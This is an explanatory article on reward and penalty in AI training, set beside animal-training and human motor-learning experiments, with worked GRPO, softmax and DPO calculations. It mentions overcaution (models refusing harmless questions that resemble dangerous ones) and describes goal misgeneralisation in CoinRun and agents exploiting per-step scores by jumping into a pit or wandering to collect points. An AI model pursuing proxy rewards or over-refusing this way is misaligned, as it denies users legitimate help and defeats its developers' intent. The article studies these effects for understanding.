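# Reward and penalty in AI training, and whether the learned behaviour holds under distraction and in new settings

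## What reward, penalty and reliability mean in AI training

Developers train many AI systems by having a person or a program grade their outputs. An algorithm then adjusts the system to make outputs like the good ones more likely and outputs like the bad ones less likely. Animal trainers work in a broadly similar way, and the two fields share words such as "reward" and "reinforcement", although they do not always use them to mean the same thing. Researchers in both fields have asked whether it works better to reward good behaviour or to discourage bad behaviour, and whether the learned behaviour lasts when the learner meets distractions or situations that its training did not contain.

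### How developers train a language model

Training changes a system's policy, which Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines as the probability that an agent takes each available action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model adds each chosen token to the text and then chooses again (*DéjàQ*, 2026). The policy is a neural network, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine the probabilities. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then apply the methods below, which they call post-training.

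*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple arithmetic problem to show how the methods differ: Alice has 3 apples, buys 2 more and gives 1 to her friend. How many does she have now?

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone supplies an example answer to a question, such as "3 + 2 = 5, and 5 − 1 = 4, so Alice has 4 apples." The algorithm raises the probability of each token in that answer, given the question and the tokens before it. It should not do the same for the tokens in the question, since developers want the model to learn to answer people, not to imitate their questions. In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks calls failing to exclude the question's tokens by far the most common mistake he sees in empirical alignment research. SFT involves no grading. The model learns to copy the supplied answers, so the mistakes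 it would have made in its own answers never appear in training.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model, which has usually been through SFT already, writes its own answers to the apples problem, and the algorithm adjusts it according to their scores. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program does the scoring by checking whether the final answer is 4. For a programming task, it might run the code against a set of tests. Zhu and colleagues give a correct response +1 and an incorrect one −1, and every token in a response gets the same score. If the model writes "3 + 2 + 1 = 6", the update therefore lowers the probability of the whole line, including the sensible "3 + 2" at the start.

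Many developers use scores of 1 and 0 instead, but an answer that scores 0 can still be penalised because the algorithm compares scores before it uses them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RL algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage, meaning how far its score is above or below the group's average. Suppose the model gives eight answers to the apples problem and six are right. The average score is 0.75, so before any rescaling each right answer has an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. The negative advantage acts as a penalty, making the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, a weakness that *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to fix. Ordinary RL therefore mixes reward and penalty in nearly every update,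 so anyone who wants to compare them has to separate them deliberately.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the checking program with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model might score a clear solution to the apples problem higher than a curt one. The algorithm then adjusts the language model towards answers that score highly.

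*Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a verification function. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* describes RLVR as the dominant way to post-train models that reason at length. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out that using a verification function avoids the cost and subjectivity of collecting preferences. However, the function only works for questions with checkable answers, so it can't be used to judge, for example, whether a reply to a grieving person was kind.

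### Reinforcement and punishment in psychology

The psychological vocabulary is older and more exact. *Module 6*, a chapter on operant conditioning in an open university textbook, traces it to Edward Thorndike, who shut hungry cats in a box with food outside. The cats tried different things until they pressed the treadle that opened the gate, and they escaped faster each time they returned to the box. Thorndike's law of effect (1905) holds that behaviour with a favourable consequence tends to recur in the same situation, and behaviour with an unfavourable one tends not to. B. F. Skinner later built boxes in which rats pressed levers and pigeons pecked keys for food, and studied how the consequences affected how often the animals responded. Psychologists call this kind of learning operant conditioning.

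Skinner's terms sort consequences in two ways. "Reinforcement" makes a behaviour more frequent and "punishment" makes it less frequent. "Positive" means that the trainer adds something and "negative" that the trainer takes something away, with no suggestion of good or bad. All four combinations can occur with a dog that jumps up at visitors, an example that Casey, Naj-Oleari and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs are more pessimistic if their owners use two or more aversive training methods*, work through:

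| | Something pleasant | Something unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| **Added** | Positive reinforcement: the owner gives attention when the dog sits, and it sits more often | Positive punishment: the owner sprays water when the dog jumps up, and it jumps less often |
| **Removed** | Negative punishment: the owner withdraws attention when the dog jumps up, and it jumps less often | Negative reinforcement: the spraying stops when all four paws are on the floor, and the dog stands that way more often |

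The spray appears twice in the table because it punishes jumping and its end reinforces standing. Casey and colleagues argue that positive punishment and negative reinforcement inevitably go together, so they divide training methods into reward-based and aversion-based ones. There is a loose parallel in language models, where the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so an update that lowers the probability of one answer must raise the probability of others.

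In psychology, "negative reinforcement" strengthens a behaviour by removing something unpleasant. For example, a person whose headache goes away after a painkiller will take one again next time. Macmillan's *Skinner's Experiments*, another textbook chapter, explicitly warns that negative reinforcement is not punishment. Some machine-learning work uses the term for the opposite effect. In the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper, it means making incorrect responses less likely, which a psychologist would consider closer to punishment. Even an experienced animal trainer, writing about AI on an internet forum, applies the term to a rat's regret after it picks the wrong door. Negative reinforcement in Skinner's sense has no obvious counterpart in RLVR, because there is no lasting unpleasant condition for a correct answer to end.

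### Two tests of reliability

A system with a high average score can still be unreliable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts: consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on how bad a failure can be. They treat all four as separate from capability. They measured the reliability of 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

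Robustness matters most for judging whether learned behaviour holds. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by running the same tasks under ordinary and altered conditions, then dividing the altered accuracy by the ordinary accuracy and capping the result at 1. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% would score 0.75. Their alterations include failing tools, reordered data fields and reworded requests, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription".

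A distraction test adds irrelevant material, called a distractor, to a task without changing the correct answer. The apples problem might gain the sentence "Her friend also has 5 pears", but Alice still has 4 apples. The extra sentence would not affect a model that had learned to track the apples, but one that had learned to combine whatever numbers appear would fail, even though it might have done just as well in training.

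The other test uses a task or setting that was absent from training, which researchers call out of distribution. In the simple video game CoinRun, for example, an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, an essay on RL, recounts that when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to the left, the agent kept running to the right. It could still get through the level, but it was pursuing a goal that had matched the intended one only in training. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

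The two tests overlap, since a completely unfamiliar kind of distractor also creates a new setting. Pretraining covers so much text that it is also hard to be sure anything was absent from a large language model's training. Claims about behaviour in unfamiliar settings therefore depend on evidence that the settings were unfamiliar.

### What an animal trainer would suggest

Dogs in obedience classes can have a problem similar to the CoinRun agent's. In *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a neuroscientist with 20 years' experience of training rats and mice asks what people who train AI might learn from animal training. Suppose a dog in a class held in a park gets a cookie for sitting when its trainer says "sit". The dog can't tell whether the cue is the word, the park, the class, the trainer or the sight of the cookie. If it has learned to respond to the accidental cues,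 it may not sit at home or for another member of the family. The neuroscientist calls this under-generalisation.

Dog trainers vary the conditions that should not affect whether a dog obeys. They practise in different places and with different people, sometimes with a reward and sometimes without. They also add increasingly difficult distractions, so that the dog learns to obey "stay" while another dog runs about or a cat walks past. For AI, the post suggests RLHF across varied prompts and scenarios, under conditions close to real use, and with deliberately misleading cues. The neuroscientist suspects that developers already do much of this and could do more of it.

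The opposite error is to generalise too broadly. A dog may sit at any command, and a bird made ill by one monarch butterfly may give up eating insects. Trainers prevent this by presenting the right cue and the most similar wrong one in the same session, with different consequences, before the habit becomes fixed. A language model that refuses a harmless question because it resembles a dangerous one has arguably made the same error.

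Two of the post's proposals are about linking feedback to the right action. Dog trainers use a clicker to mark the exact moment of the right movement, because a dog could connect a treat that arrives seconds later with anything it did in between. The equivalent for a model would be feedback on the specific token or passage where its answer went right or wrong. After a punishment, an animal can also know that it made a mistake but not what to do instead, so a trainer shows it the right response and repeats the trial immediately. A model could go back to the point just before its mistake and try again, or a person could pick a better answer from the model's ten most probable alternatives.

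The remaining proposals draw more on biology. Young mammals learn more readily than adults, so the neuroscientist would begin RLHF very early and continue it throughout training. Trained behaviour also fades when its consequences stop (psychologists call this extinction), as when a puppy that has learned not to jump up goes home to a family that never enforces the rule. The neuroscientist therefore suggests continuing alignment training after release. The first version of the post assumed that models keep learning from individual users' feedback, but the neuroscientist corrected this after readers objected. The neuroscientist, who disclaims expertise in AI, offers all six ideas as proposals and would most like to see three investigated: early alignment training, marking combined with retries, and training after release.

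### Whether a model receives its reward

A more basic objection to the comparison with dog training is that the model receives nothing like a biscuit. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* explains that the model acts over many episodes, and a separate function scores its actions afterwards. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the network, then changes the parameters to make the well-scored actions more probable. The model never receives the score as something to enjoy or look forward to. The essay compares this process to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the others. This would eventually produce a dog that sits on command, without any dog ever having had a treat.

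The comparison with breeding is rough, because gradient descent is far more directed. It calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the scored actions, while a breeder need not know why one dog sits and another does not. The point about the biscuit still holds, and Alex Turner made it earlier in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where he proposed calling reward a "cognition-updater". If someone presses the reward button when a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do that, and those computations were probably about rubbish.

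The scope of Turner's argument is disputed. His case concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and include the algorithms common in language-model training. The LessWrong question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with him and held that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. A developer can also build a system that takes the score as an input. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* accepts that even ordinary RL could favour a model with an internal goal that closely tracks the score. A language model does not receive reward during RLVR, but whether it comes to pursue something like reward is an empirical question.

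The comparison with animal training holds where it concerns the information that rewards give the learner. In CoinRun, "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same scores, so the scores could not distinguish the two rules. A dog taught in a single park faces the same ambiguity, and the remedy in both cases is to vary the accidental cues. This explanation does not require the learner to want anything. Animals and AI models also share the problem of credit, which is working out which actions earned the reward, but the source of the difficulty differs. For animals, the delay itself is a problem, and *Module 6* cites research in which shorter gaps between action and consequence produced faster learning. For a language model, the delay does not matter, but one score covers hundreds of tokens.

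Rewards in AI training do not depend on appetite, as they do for animals. Thorndike's cats worked because they were hungry, and a reward loses its force for an animal that has had enough of it. A model's thousandth +1 is the same number as its first. In GRPO the signal does vanish once every answer in a group is correct, but only because the group's average reward is subtracted from each answer's reward. Extinction, in which a habit fades once rewards stop, also works differently. *Two notions of a goal*, another LessWrong post, notes that an agent with a training cut-off acts after deployment without learning further, whereas people act and learn at the same time. A released model with fixed weights will not lose a habit just because rewards have stopped, though later training can overwrite it.

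Fear and stress do not carry over to AI training either, which matters when choosing between reward and penalty. Casey and colleagues list the usual arguments against aversive methods with dogs. Some concern emotion, because many unwanted behaviours begin in anxiety, and harsh treatment may deepen it or lead to aggression. There is no need to assume that a negative number in an update has any such effect. Other arguments concern information. A dog that feels an electric shock while approaching a child may connect the shock with children, and punishment alone does not show a dog what it should have done. Similar problems arise in a language model, where a penalty can fall on the sound steps of a wrong answer and does not specify the right one.

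## Experiments on animals and people: reward against punishment

The claim that reward trains more reliably than punishment comes mostly from work with dogs. According to *Professional dog trainers' perspectives on training methods* (2026), reward-based training consistently does as well as aversive training or better, with one notable exception, but much of the evidence is correlational. For example, a survey by Blackwell, Bolster and colleagues (2012), *The use of electronic collars for training domestic dogs*, found that owners who used rewards for problems with recall or chasing reported success more often. Those owners may also have been better trainers, or had dogs with milder problems. Direct comparisons have had more mixed results. Vieira de Castro, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *Improving dog training methods*, counted nine in dogs and horses. Five favoured reward, one favoured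 aversive methods and three found no difference.

### Electronic collars and recall

An electronic collar, or e-collar, delivers an electric shock to a dog's neck when the trainer presses a button. In *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*, China, Mills and Cooper (2020) studied three groups of 21 pet dogs with problems off the lead. Most of the dogs chased sheep or other animals. Trainers nominated by the collar manufacturers taught the first group with e-collars, pairing a warning vibration with the shock so that a dog could avoid the shock by obeying. The same trainers taught the second group without shocks, using food and pressure on the lead. Trainers from an association that does not support e-collars taught the third group, mainly with food.

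The dogs had up to 150 minutes of training over five days, mostly in fields with other dogs and penned sheep and chickens nearby. Every dog wore either a live or a dummy collar, so that the person scoring the videos could not tell the groups apart. The scorer assessed two commands, "come" and "sit". A dog obeyed "come" if it started towards the trainer, at any speed, within 10 seconds.

| | E-collar | Same trainers, no shocks | Reward-focused trainers |
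|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed first "come" | 71.0% | 72.4% | 82.5% |
| Obeyed first "sit" | 76.8% | 72.7% | 83.5% |
| Disobeyed "come" | 2.7% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Average time to respond to "come" | 1.35 s | 1.24 s | 1.13 s |

The reward-focused group obeyed the first command significantly more often than either of the other groups, and responded faster than the e-collar group. Outright disobedience was rare in all three groups and did not differ significantly between them.

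However, the groups differed in their trainers as well as their tools. The researchers assigned dogs to the first two groups at random, but the third group trained four months later, in spring, with dogs they had picked to match. Its trainers gave food about five times as often and usually gave a single spoken cue. The other trainers used hand signals and the lead much more, sometimes with what looked like sharp pulls. Any of these differences could explain a gap of about ten percentage points. The comparison between the two groups that shared trainers is cleaner, and it showed no detectable effect of the e-collar on how often dogs obeyed the first command. This supports China and colleagues' conclusion that e-collars are unnecessary for teaching recall. It is weaker support for the idea that reward works better than punishment, because both of those groups received some food and some unpleasant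 handling.

In a commentary, *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*, Sargisson and McLean (2021) objected that the conclusions went well beyond the results. They pointed out that nobody had measured the dogs' behaviour before training and that the dogs were already obedient in the first session. This is a serious problem because the rate of obedience did not change between the first day and the fifth. The trial recorded how dogs behaved during training, which is much weaker evidence of what they learned. Sargisson and McLean also argued that shocks deter best when they are intense and given as punishment, without a warning that lets the dog avoid them. In *Response*, Cooper, Mills and China (2021) replied that the trainers had followed the approach recommended by the collar industry. They added that earlier reports on the same project had found no difference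 between the groups in how well the dogs retained what they had learned. The trial did not test the dogs in a new setting.

### A planned trial with a surprise test

The 2021 paper by Vieira de Castro and colleagues describes a better design for this question. It would randomly divide 30 Portuguese working dogs, 10 military and 20 police, into a reward group and a mixed group, balancing them for age, sex, breed and experience. Handlers in the reward group could give pleasant things or take them away. Handlers in the mixed group could also jerk the lead or shout, but neither group could use e-collars or pinch collars.

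Each dog would learn to refuse food thrown at its feet, stop halfway through a recall, fetch a dumbbell and put three objects in a basket. The number of sessions needed, up to 45 per exercise, would measure the speed of learning. Three experts who did not know the dogs' groups would then score each dog's reliability in a test without leads, treats or punishments, which the dogs would repeat six months later. During the test, two pieces of food would land unexpectedly beside the dog just before it had to fetch the dumbbell, so it would have to combine two separately learned exercises while ignoring a distraction.

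The paper is a protocol written before the training began, so it has no results and adds no evidence yet for either method. Even a clear result would call for some caution, because all 30 dogs had previously had mixed training and the handlers would decide when a dog had learned an exercise.

### Stopping a chase

*Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods* (Johnson and Wynne, 2024) compared ways to stop dogs from chasing a lure, a piece of plastic that a motor pulled quickly around a field. This is much harder to teach than "sit", because dogs enjoy the chase itself. The researchers selected 19 dogs that chased consistently, assigned them randomly to three groups and used the same two trainers throughout.

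With the eight e-collar dogs, the trainer said "banana" and gave a shock when the dog reached the lure. Two of these dogs needed more than the 20 shocks that the ethics committee allowed, so the researchers removed them, leaving six. The other 11 dogs first spent a 20-minute session in a pen, where the trainer said "banana" and dropped a treat into a bowl every five seconds during the active periods. In later sessions, the trainer said the word when a dog had run 23 metres towards the lure, and dropped a treat into a bowl at the start. Five of these dogs began with a lure moving at full speed. The other six began with a stationary lure, which was supposed to speed up only as they succeeded.

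The e-collar dogs stopped running at the lure within one or two sessions. On the last day, with no shocks or treats, all six left it alone in three tests in the same arena: one with the word, one without it, and one in which the trainer and owner stepped away. None of the 11 food-trained dogs passed any test. Three of the six in the gradual group had learned to return from a stationary lure, but they ignored the word once it moved.

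Critics blamed the food training. Bastos, Warren and Krupenye (2024), in *What evidence can validate a dog training method?*, questioned the protocols and noted that the food-trained dogs had never learned anything to do in place of chasing. illis.se's *A critique of the “banana” shock collar study*, a blog post by an open opponent of e-collars, argues that the dogs needed to practise running back to the trainer before they met the lure. The dogs had learned the word at close range, in a pen, and a dog that ignored it in the field went on enjoying the chase. The post also objects that the senior trainer, whose recommendations helped to shape the procedures, uses e-collars in his own work. Johnson and Wynne concede that slower training, more practice with the word, or a toy as the reward might have worked, and that the food groups had one session fewer with the lure. They defend the short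 schedule by pointing out that speed is one of the advantages claimed for e-collars.

The study is good evidence that well-timed shocks can quickly stop a dog from doing something it badly wants to do, even with a strong distraction in front of it. But it barely tested whether rewards can do the same, because the food-trained dogs hardly ever made the response that would have earned one. An earlier experiment with 42 police dogs, which Johnson and Wynne summarise, had a similar problem. The e-collar worked on 39 dogs and a pinch collar on 32, but the third method, a signal that a reward was being withdrawn, was properly tested on only four because the other 38 never learned to respond to the signal.

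Every e-collar dog yelped when shocked. Vieira de Castro, Fuchs and colleagues (2020) studied 92 pet dogs in *Does training method matter?*. Dogs from the schools that used the most aversive training showed more signs of stress, larger rises in the stress hormone cortisol and more "pessimistic" responses to an ambiguous food bowl than dogs from reward-based schools. However, the owners had chosen the schools, so the dogs were not randomly assigned.

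### Whether the dogs still obey elsewhere

Johnson and Wynne ran their fourth test in a new arena, with a soft toy as the lure. According to their results section, four of the six e-collar dogs passed, two by turning back on hearing "banana" and two by never setting off. The abstract reports that 67% chased the lure, which appears to reverse the figure. The drop from six dogs to four suggests that the training was partly tied to its original circumstances, but the difference is only two dogs.

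The test also changed the place and the lure together, so it can't show which change mattered. All the dogs wore their collars throughout the five days, so a dog that had learned only that chasing hurts while the collar is on could have passed every test. The study can't be used to compare how well reward and punishment carry over to a new place, because the food-trained dogs had already failed in the old one.

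Hunters in New Zealand must put their dogs through aversion training before taking them into areas where kiwi live. The dogs receive a shock when they touch a stuffed or frozen bird. In the studies that Johnson and Wynne review, only 12.7% of 55 dogs showed any interest in the training birds a year later, and training records for nearly 1,200 dogs showed that the aversion weakened somewhat after three years. Cooper and colleagues point out that these studies provide no evidence about how the dogs behave around live kiwi in the field. The dogs may have connected the shock with the model, or with something else about the training session.

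Lasting avoidance can also have other causes. In a Norwegian experiment with 114 dogs and free-roaming sheep, also in Johnson and Wynne's review, only 14 dogs came close enough to receive shocks. By the following year, their chasing had fallen more than that of the other dogs. But the dogs that had received no shocks had also lost interest in sheep, so some of the change probably came from having met sheep before.

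It is still unclear how location affects the learned behaviour. To test this directly, researchers could train dogs to the same standard with either rewards or punishments, then change only the location. They could test the effect of removing the collar separately.

### Speed and retention in human movement

Researchers can control rewards and punishments more tightly when people learn a simple movement. *Punishment Leads to Greater Sensorimotor Learning But Less Movement Variability* (Roth, Lokesh and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Galea and colleagues (2015) in which people moved a cursor through a target by hand. The experimenters then rotated the cursor's path, so people had to aim to one side to hit the target. Some participants gained small sums of money based on their accuracy, while others lost small sums. Those who lost money adapted faster, but those who gained money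 retained more of the new movement after the feedback stopped.

Punishment did not again produce faster learning than reward in the experiment by Roth and colleagues, so their result does not support the idea that punishment is better for speed and reward for durability. Their 68 participants reached for a target without seeing their hands. After 50 practice reaches, the experimenters secretly made hits more likely on one side. The probability of a hit was 1/2 + θ/6 for θ between −3 and 3, where θ is how far a reach deviated towards that side, in standard deviations of the person's practice reaches. A person's usual reach therefore succeeded half the time, and one that deviated by 1.5 standard deviations towards that side succeeded three-quarters of the time.

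The reward group heard a pleasant sound and gained money for each hit, while the punishment group heard an unpleasant sound and lost money for each miss. Nothing happened otherwise, so both groups could tell from every reach whether they had hit the target. The punishment group shifted its aim further in the right direction but did not learn faster. Its movements also seemed to vary less. A second experiment, in which 34 people did not need to change their aim, confirmed that punishment reduced the variation.

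That result goes against an earlier explanation by Song and colleagues (2020), who found faster learning and more variable movement under punishment and suggested that punishment makes people explore. Roth and colleagues reply that someone who is learning quickly will change their aim from one reach to the next, which can look like extra variation. The effect of punishment on learning speed seems to depend on the task and the feedback. Better retention after reward is promising, but Galea and colleagues tested it by withholding feedback in the same task rather than by testing people in a new one.

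### What could apply to a neural network

These experiments tested animals and people, not AI systems. They can suggest hypotheses about AI systems in cases where the difficulty lies in the information the learner receives.

The chasing study suggests that reward works badly when the learner almost never does the right thing. A language model has a similar problem when all its sampled answers are wrong, because GRPO then gives it no signal. A fixed score of −1 would still make those answers less likely, so penalties might be most useful on problems that the model rarely solves.

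A second hypothesis is that the learned behaviour depends on cues present during training. A dog may learn that chasing is unsafe only in one field, or only while it wears a collar. A model might similarly learn to avoid a behaviour only when a prompt resembles those used in training. Good results on familiar prompts could not rule this out, just as the e-collar dogs' perfect record in the first arena could not rule it out for them.

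The third is about contingencies, meaning how consistently a consequence follows an action. China and colleagues suspect that their reward-focused trainers did well partly because one clear cue led to one clear consequence. In a study of beagles that Cooper and colleagues cite, badly timed shocks produced more stress and worse learning. How consistently scores follow the intended behaviour might likewise affect a model's learning more than whether the scores are positive or negative.

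The human results are harder to apply to AI training. Paying people for hits affected them differently from fining them for misses, even though both gave the same information. In GRPO, switching from rewarding right answers to penalising wrong ones would have no effect. If six of eight answers to the apples problem are right, scoring right answers 0 and wrong ones −1, instead of 1 and 0, lowers the average from 0.75 to −0.25 but leaves every advantage the same. Reward and penalty can have different effects in such a system only if the developer changes something else, such as which answers the algorithm learns from or how heavily it weights them.

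## Mathematical analysis: how a reward and a penalty change a model

Researchers can calculate how a single reward or penalty changes a model's probabilities. Most of these calculations assume that training can adjust each token separately. But a real network shares its weights across all tokens and prompts, so an update for one answer also changes others. The calculations show which effects to expect, but researchers have to measure the size of those effects in training runs.

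### When the sign is bookkeeping

As the apples example showed, moving every score up or down by the same amount makes no difference to GRPO. In the form that Zhu and colleagues give, GRPO also divides each answer's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. This step, called advantage normalisation, removes differences in the size of the scores as well. Suppose a model gives four answers to a problem and only one is right:

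| Score if right | Score if wrong | Average | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.75 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.50 | 0.87 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

All three schemes produce the same update, so only the share of right answers matters. If that share is s, a right answer has an advantage of √((1 − s)/s) and a wrong one has −√(s/(1 − s)). With three right answers out of four, each right answer gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. GRPO therefore gives the rarer outcome more weight per answer.

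If all four answers are wrong, normalisation turns every score into 0 and the model gets no training signal, whereas raw scores of −1 would still change it. Zhu and colleagues therefore switched normalisation off when they trained models only on wrong answers, which all scored −1.

Reward models complicate matters further because they give graded scores. A reply that scores 0.6 has a positive advantage in a group that averages 0.4 and a negative one in a group that averages 0.8, so whether it earns a reward or a penalty depends on the other replies in its group. Zhu and colleagues point out that this cannot happen with right-or-wrong scoring, which lets them separate reward from penalty cleanly.

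### When the sign matters

Adding a constant to every score is harmless when each answer gets exactly one score, but not when an agent gets a score at every step, because a longer episode then includes the constant more times.

Suppose an agent in a simple game can fall into a pit after 2 steps, for a score of −10, or reach a goal after 12 steps, for a score of 0. Either outcome ends the game, which otherwise stops after 100 steps. The developer can also add a fixed score for each step:

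| Score per step | Total for the pit | Total for the goal | Total for wandering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −14 | −24 | −200 | Pit |
| −0.5 | −11 | −6 | −50 | Goal |
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 | Goal and wandering tie |
| +1 | −8 | 12 | 100 | Wandering |

A developer might subtract 2 points per step to make the agent hurry, but the agent would then jump into the pit to stop losing points. If each step instead earns a point, the agent avoids the goal, because reaching it ends the supply of points. If c is the score per step, the pit beats the goal when −10 + 2c > 12c, which means c is below −1. Wandering beats the goal whenever c is above 0. The goal is the single best choice only when c is between −1 and 0, although a small bonus for reaching it would break the tie with wandering at 0.

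Swapping the signs of the reward and the penalty can reverse what a model learns to do. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes, who studies the safety of RL agents, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games. It gets better and better at winning when it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but would get better and better at losing if the two numbers were exchanged.

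### What one update does to each token

A language model calculates a raw number, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Zhu and colleagues analyse an objective in which the probability of each token in an answer is multiplied by the answer's score, +1 or −1. To find the update, they calculate how that probability responds to a small change in each logit. Call the chosen token's probability p. Raising its own logit increases both the top and the bottom of the softmax fraction, and the rate of change works out as p − p², or p(1 − p). Raising the logit of another token, with probability q, increases only the bottom of the fraction, and the rate of change is −pq. The logits therefore move in proportion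 to these amounts:

| | Chosen token | Any other token |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | +p(1 − p) | −pq |
| Penalty | −p(1 − p) | +pq |

Suppose a model is solving the apples problem and has written "She buys 2 more, so we". To keep the numbers manageable, suppose also that it has only four possible next tokens:

| Next token | Probability | Change after rewarding "add" | Change after penalising "subtract" |
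|---|---|---|---|
| "subtract" (wrong) | 0.50 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| "add" (right) | 0.30 | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| "include" (right) | 0.15 | −0.045 | +0.075 |
| "purple" (nonsense) | 0.05 | −0.015 | +0.025 |

If the logits change by exactly these amounts, both updates raise the probability of "add" to about 0.37. The reward lowers "include", which is also right, from 0.150 to 0.144 because it pushes down every word that the model did not write. The penalty raises "include" to 0.170 and "purple" to only 0.054.

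Repeated rewards keep raising the probability of the chosen wording towards 1, which lowers the probability of other good answers. Zhu and colleagues use this to explain why their models gave less varied answers after training on rewards alone, while training on penalties alone kept the variety.

A penalty boosts the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities the model already gives them, which works well here because the second most likely token is right. If the token at 0.30 had been "divide", that mistake would have received the largest boost, and removing it would have taken further penalties. A right token with a probability of 0.001 would have received a boost of only 0.0005. This is why Zhu and colleagues describe penalties as refining knowledge that a model already has.

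The model's existing preferences also limit the damage from a penalty. Zhu and colleagues compare the penalty with another common way to keep answers varied, an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more evenly. For the same four tokens, their entropy bonus formula raises the logit of "purple" by 0.093 and that of "add" by only 0.019. The penalty raises the logit of "add" six times as much as that of "purple".

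Because of the factor 1 − p, a penalty has little effect on tokens about which the model is nearly certain. For example, if the model gave the first "3" in the wrong answer "3 + 2 + 1 = 6" a probability of 0.99, a penalty lowers its logit by only 0.0099. Common grammar and routine steps are therefore mostly unaffected, but a penalty has a larger effect on a sound step that the model was unsure about.

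*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same formula. Because each boost is proportional to current probability, the most likely of the remaining tokens gains a larger lead over the others. In the example, "add" starts out twice as likely as "include" and ends up 2.16 times as likely. The paper calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic and argues that it deprives less common but valid lines of reasoning of probability.

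Both readings can be right, depending on which token receives the penalty. Penalising "subtract", the most likely token, made the four probabilities more even overall, whereas penalising an unlikely token makes the probabilities less even.

### Penalising a token that was already unlikely

Many RL algorithms use the logarithm of the probability. The simplest, REINFORCE, multiplies an answer's score by the gradient of its log-probability. Using the log-probability divides every change in the table of formulas by p, so a penalty lowers the chosen token's logit by 1 − p and raises each other token's logit by its own q. For "subtract", where p is 0.5, all the changes double and keep their direction.

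The division makes no difference on average when the model trains on its own fresh answers. A token with probability p appears in a fraction p of those answers, so the average push is again p(1 − p). The loss that Zhu and colleagues used in their training runs divides by the token's probability at the time of sampling, so its first update is the same as in the logarithmic form.

The two forms come apart when a stored answer contains a token that the model would now rarely write. Penalising "purple" lowers its logit by 0.0475 in the probability form and by 0.95 in the logarithmic form, which is 20 times as much. A full step of the logarithmic form has these effects:

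| Next token | Before | After penalising "purple" |
|---|---|---|
| "subtract" (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| "add" (right) | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| "include" (right) | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| "purple" (nonsense) | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The penalty removed most of the nonsense, but it also made both right tokens less likely, and the wrong token that was already most likely gained twice as much probability as the nonsense lost. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves that the output that was already most likely will gain probability, and adds that the effect grows stronger as the penalised output becomes rarer. The effect does not require a large network. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in logistic regression, a much simpler model that also uses softmax. *SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in RL for language models, where it makes answers less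 diverse.

### When the preferred answer also becomes less likely

A related failure occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. DPO widens the gap between their log-probabilities, which can happen even as both answers become less likely. If the preferred answer's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the rejected one's from 0.2 to 0.02, the preferred answer goes from twice as likely as the rejected one to ten times as likely. Together the two answers lose 0.38 of probability, which goes to other answers that nobody compared.

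Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They showed that it can happen with one prompt and single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. In Gemma-2B, another small model, the probability of "No" fell less, from 0.65 to 0.44. Displacement is harmless when the probability moves to an equivalent answer. For example, when they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", most of the probability moved from "Yes" to variants such as "yes".

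*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon. However, softmax alone does not explain the result for OLMo-1B. "No" was already the most likely output, so squeezing should have raised its probability. Razin and colleagues attribute the fall in its probability to how the network represents words.

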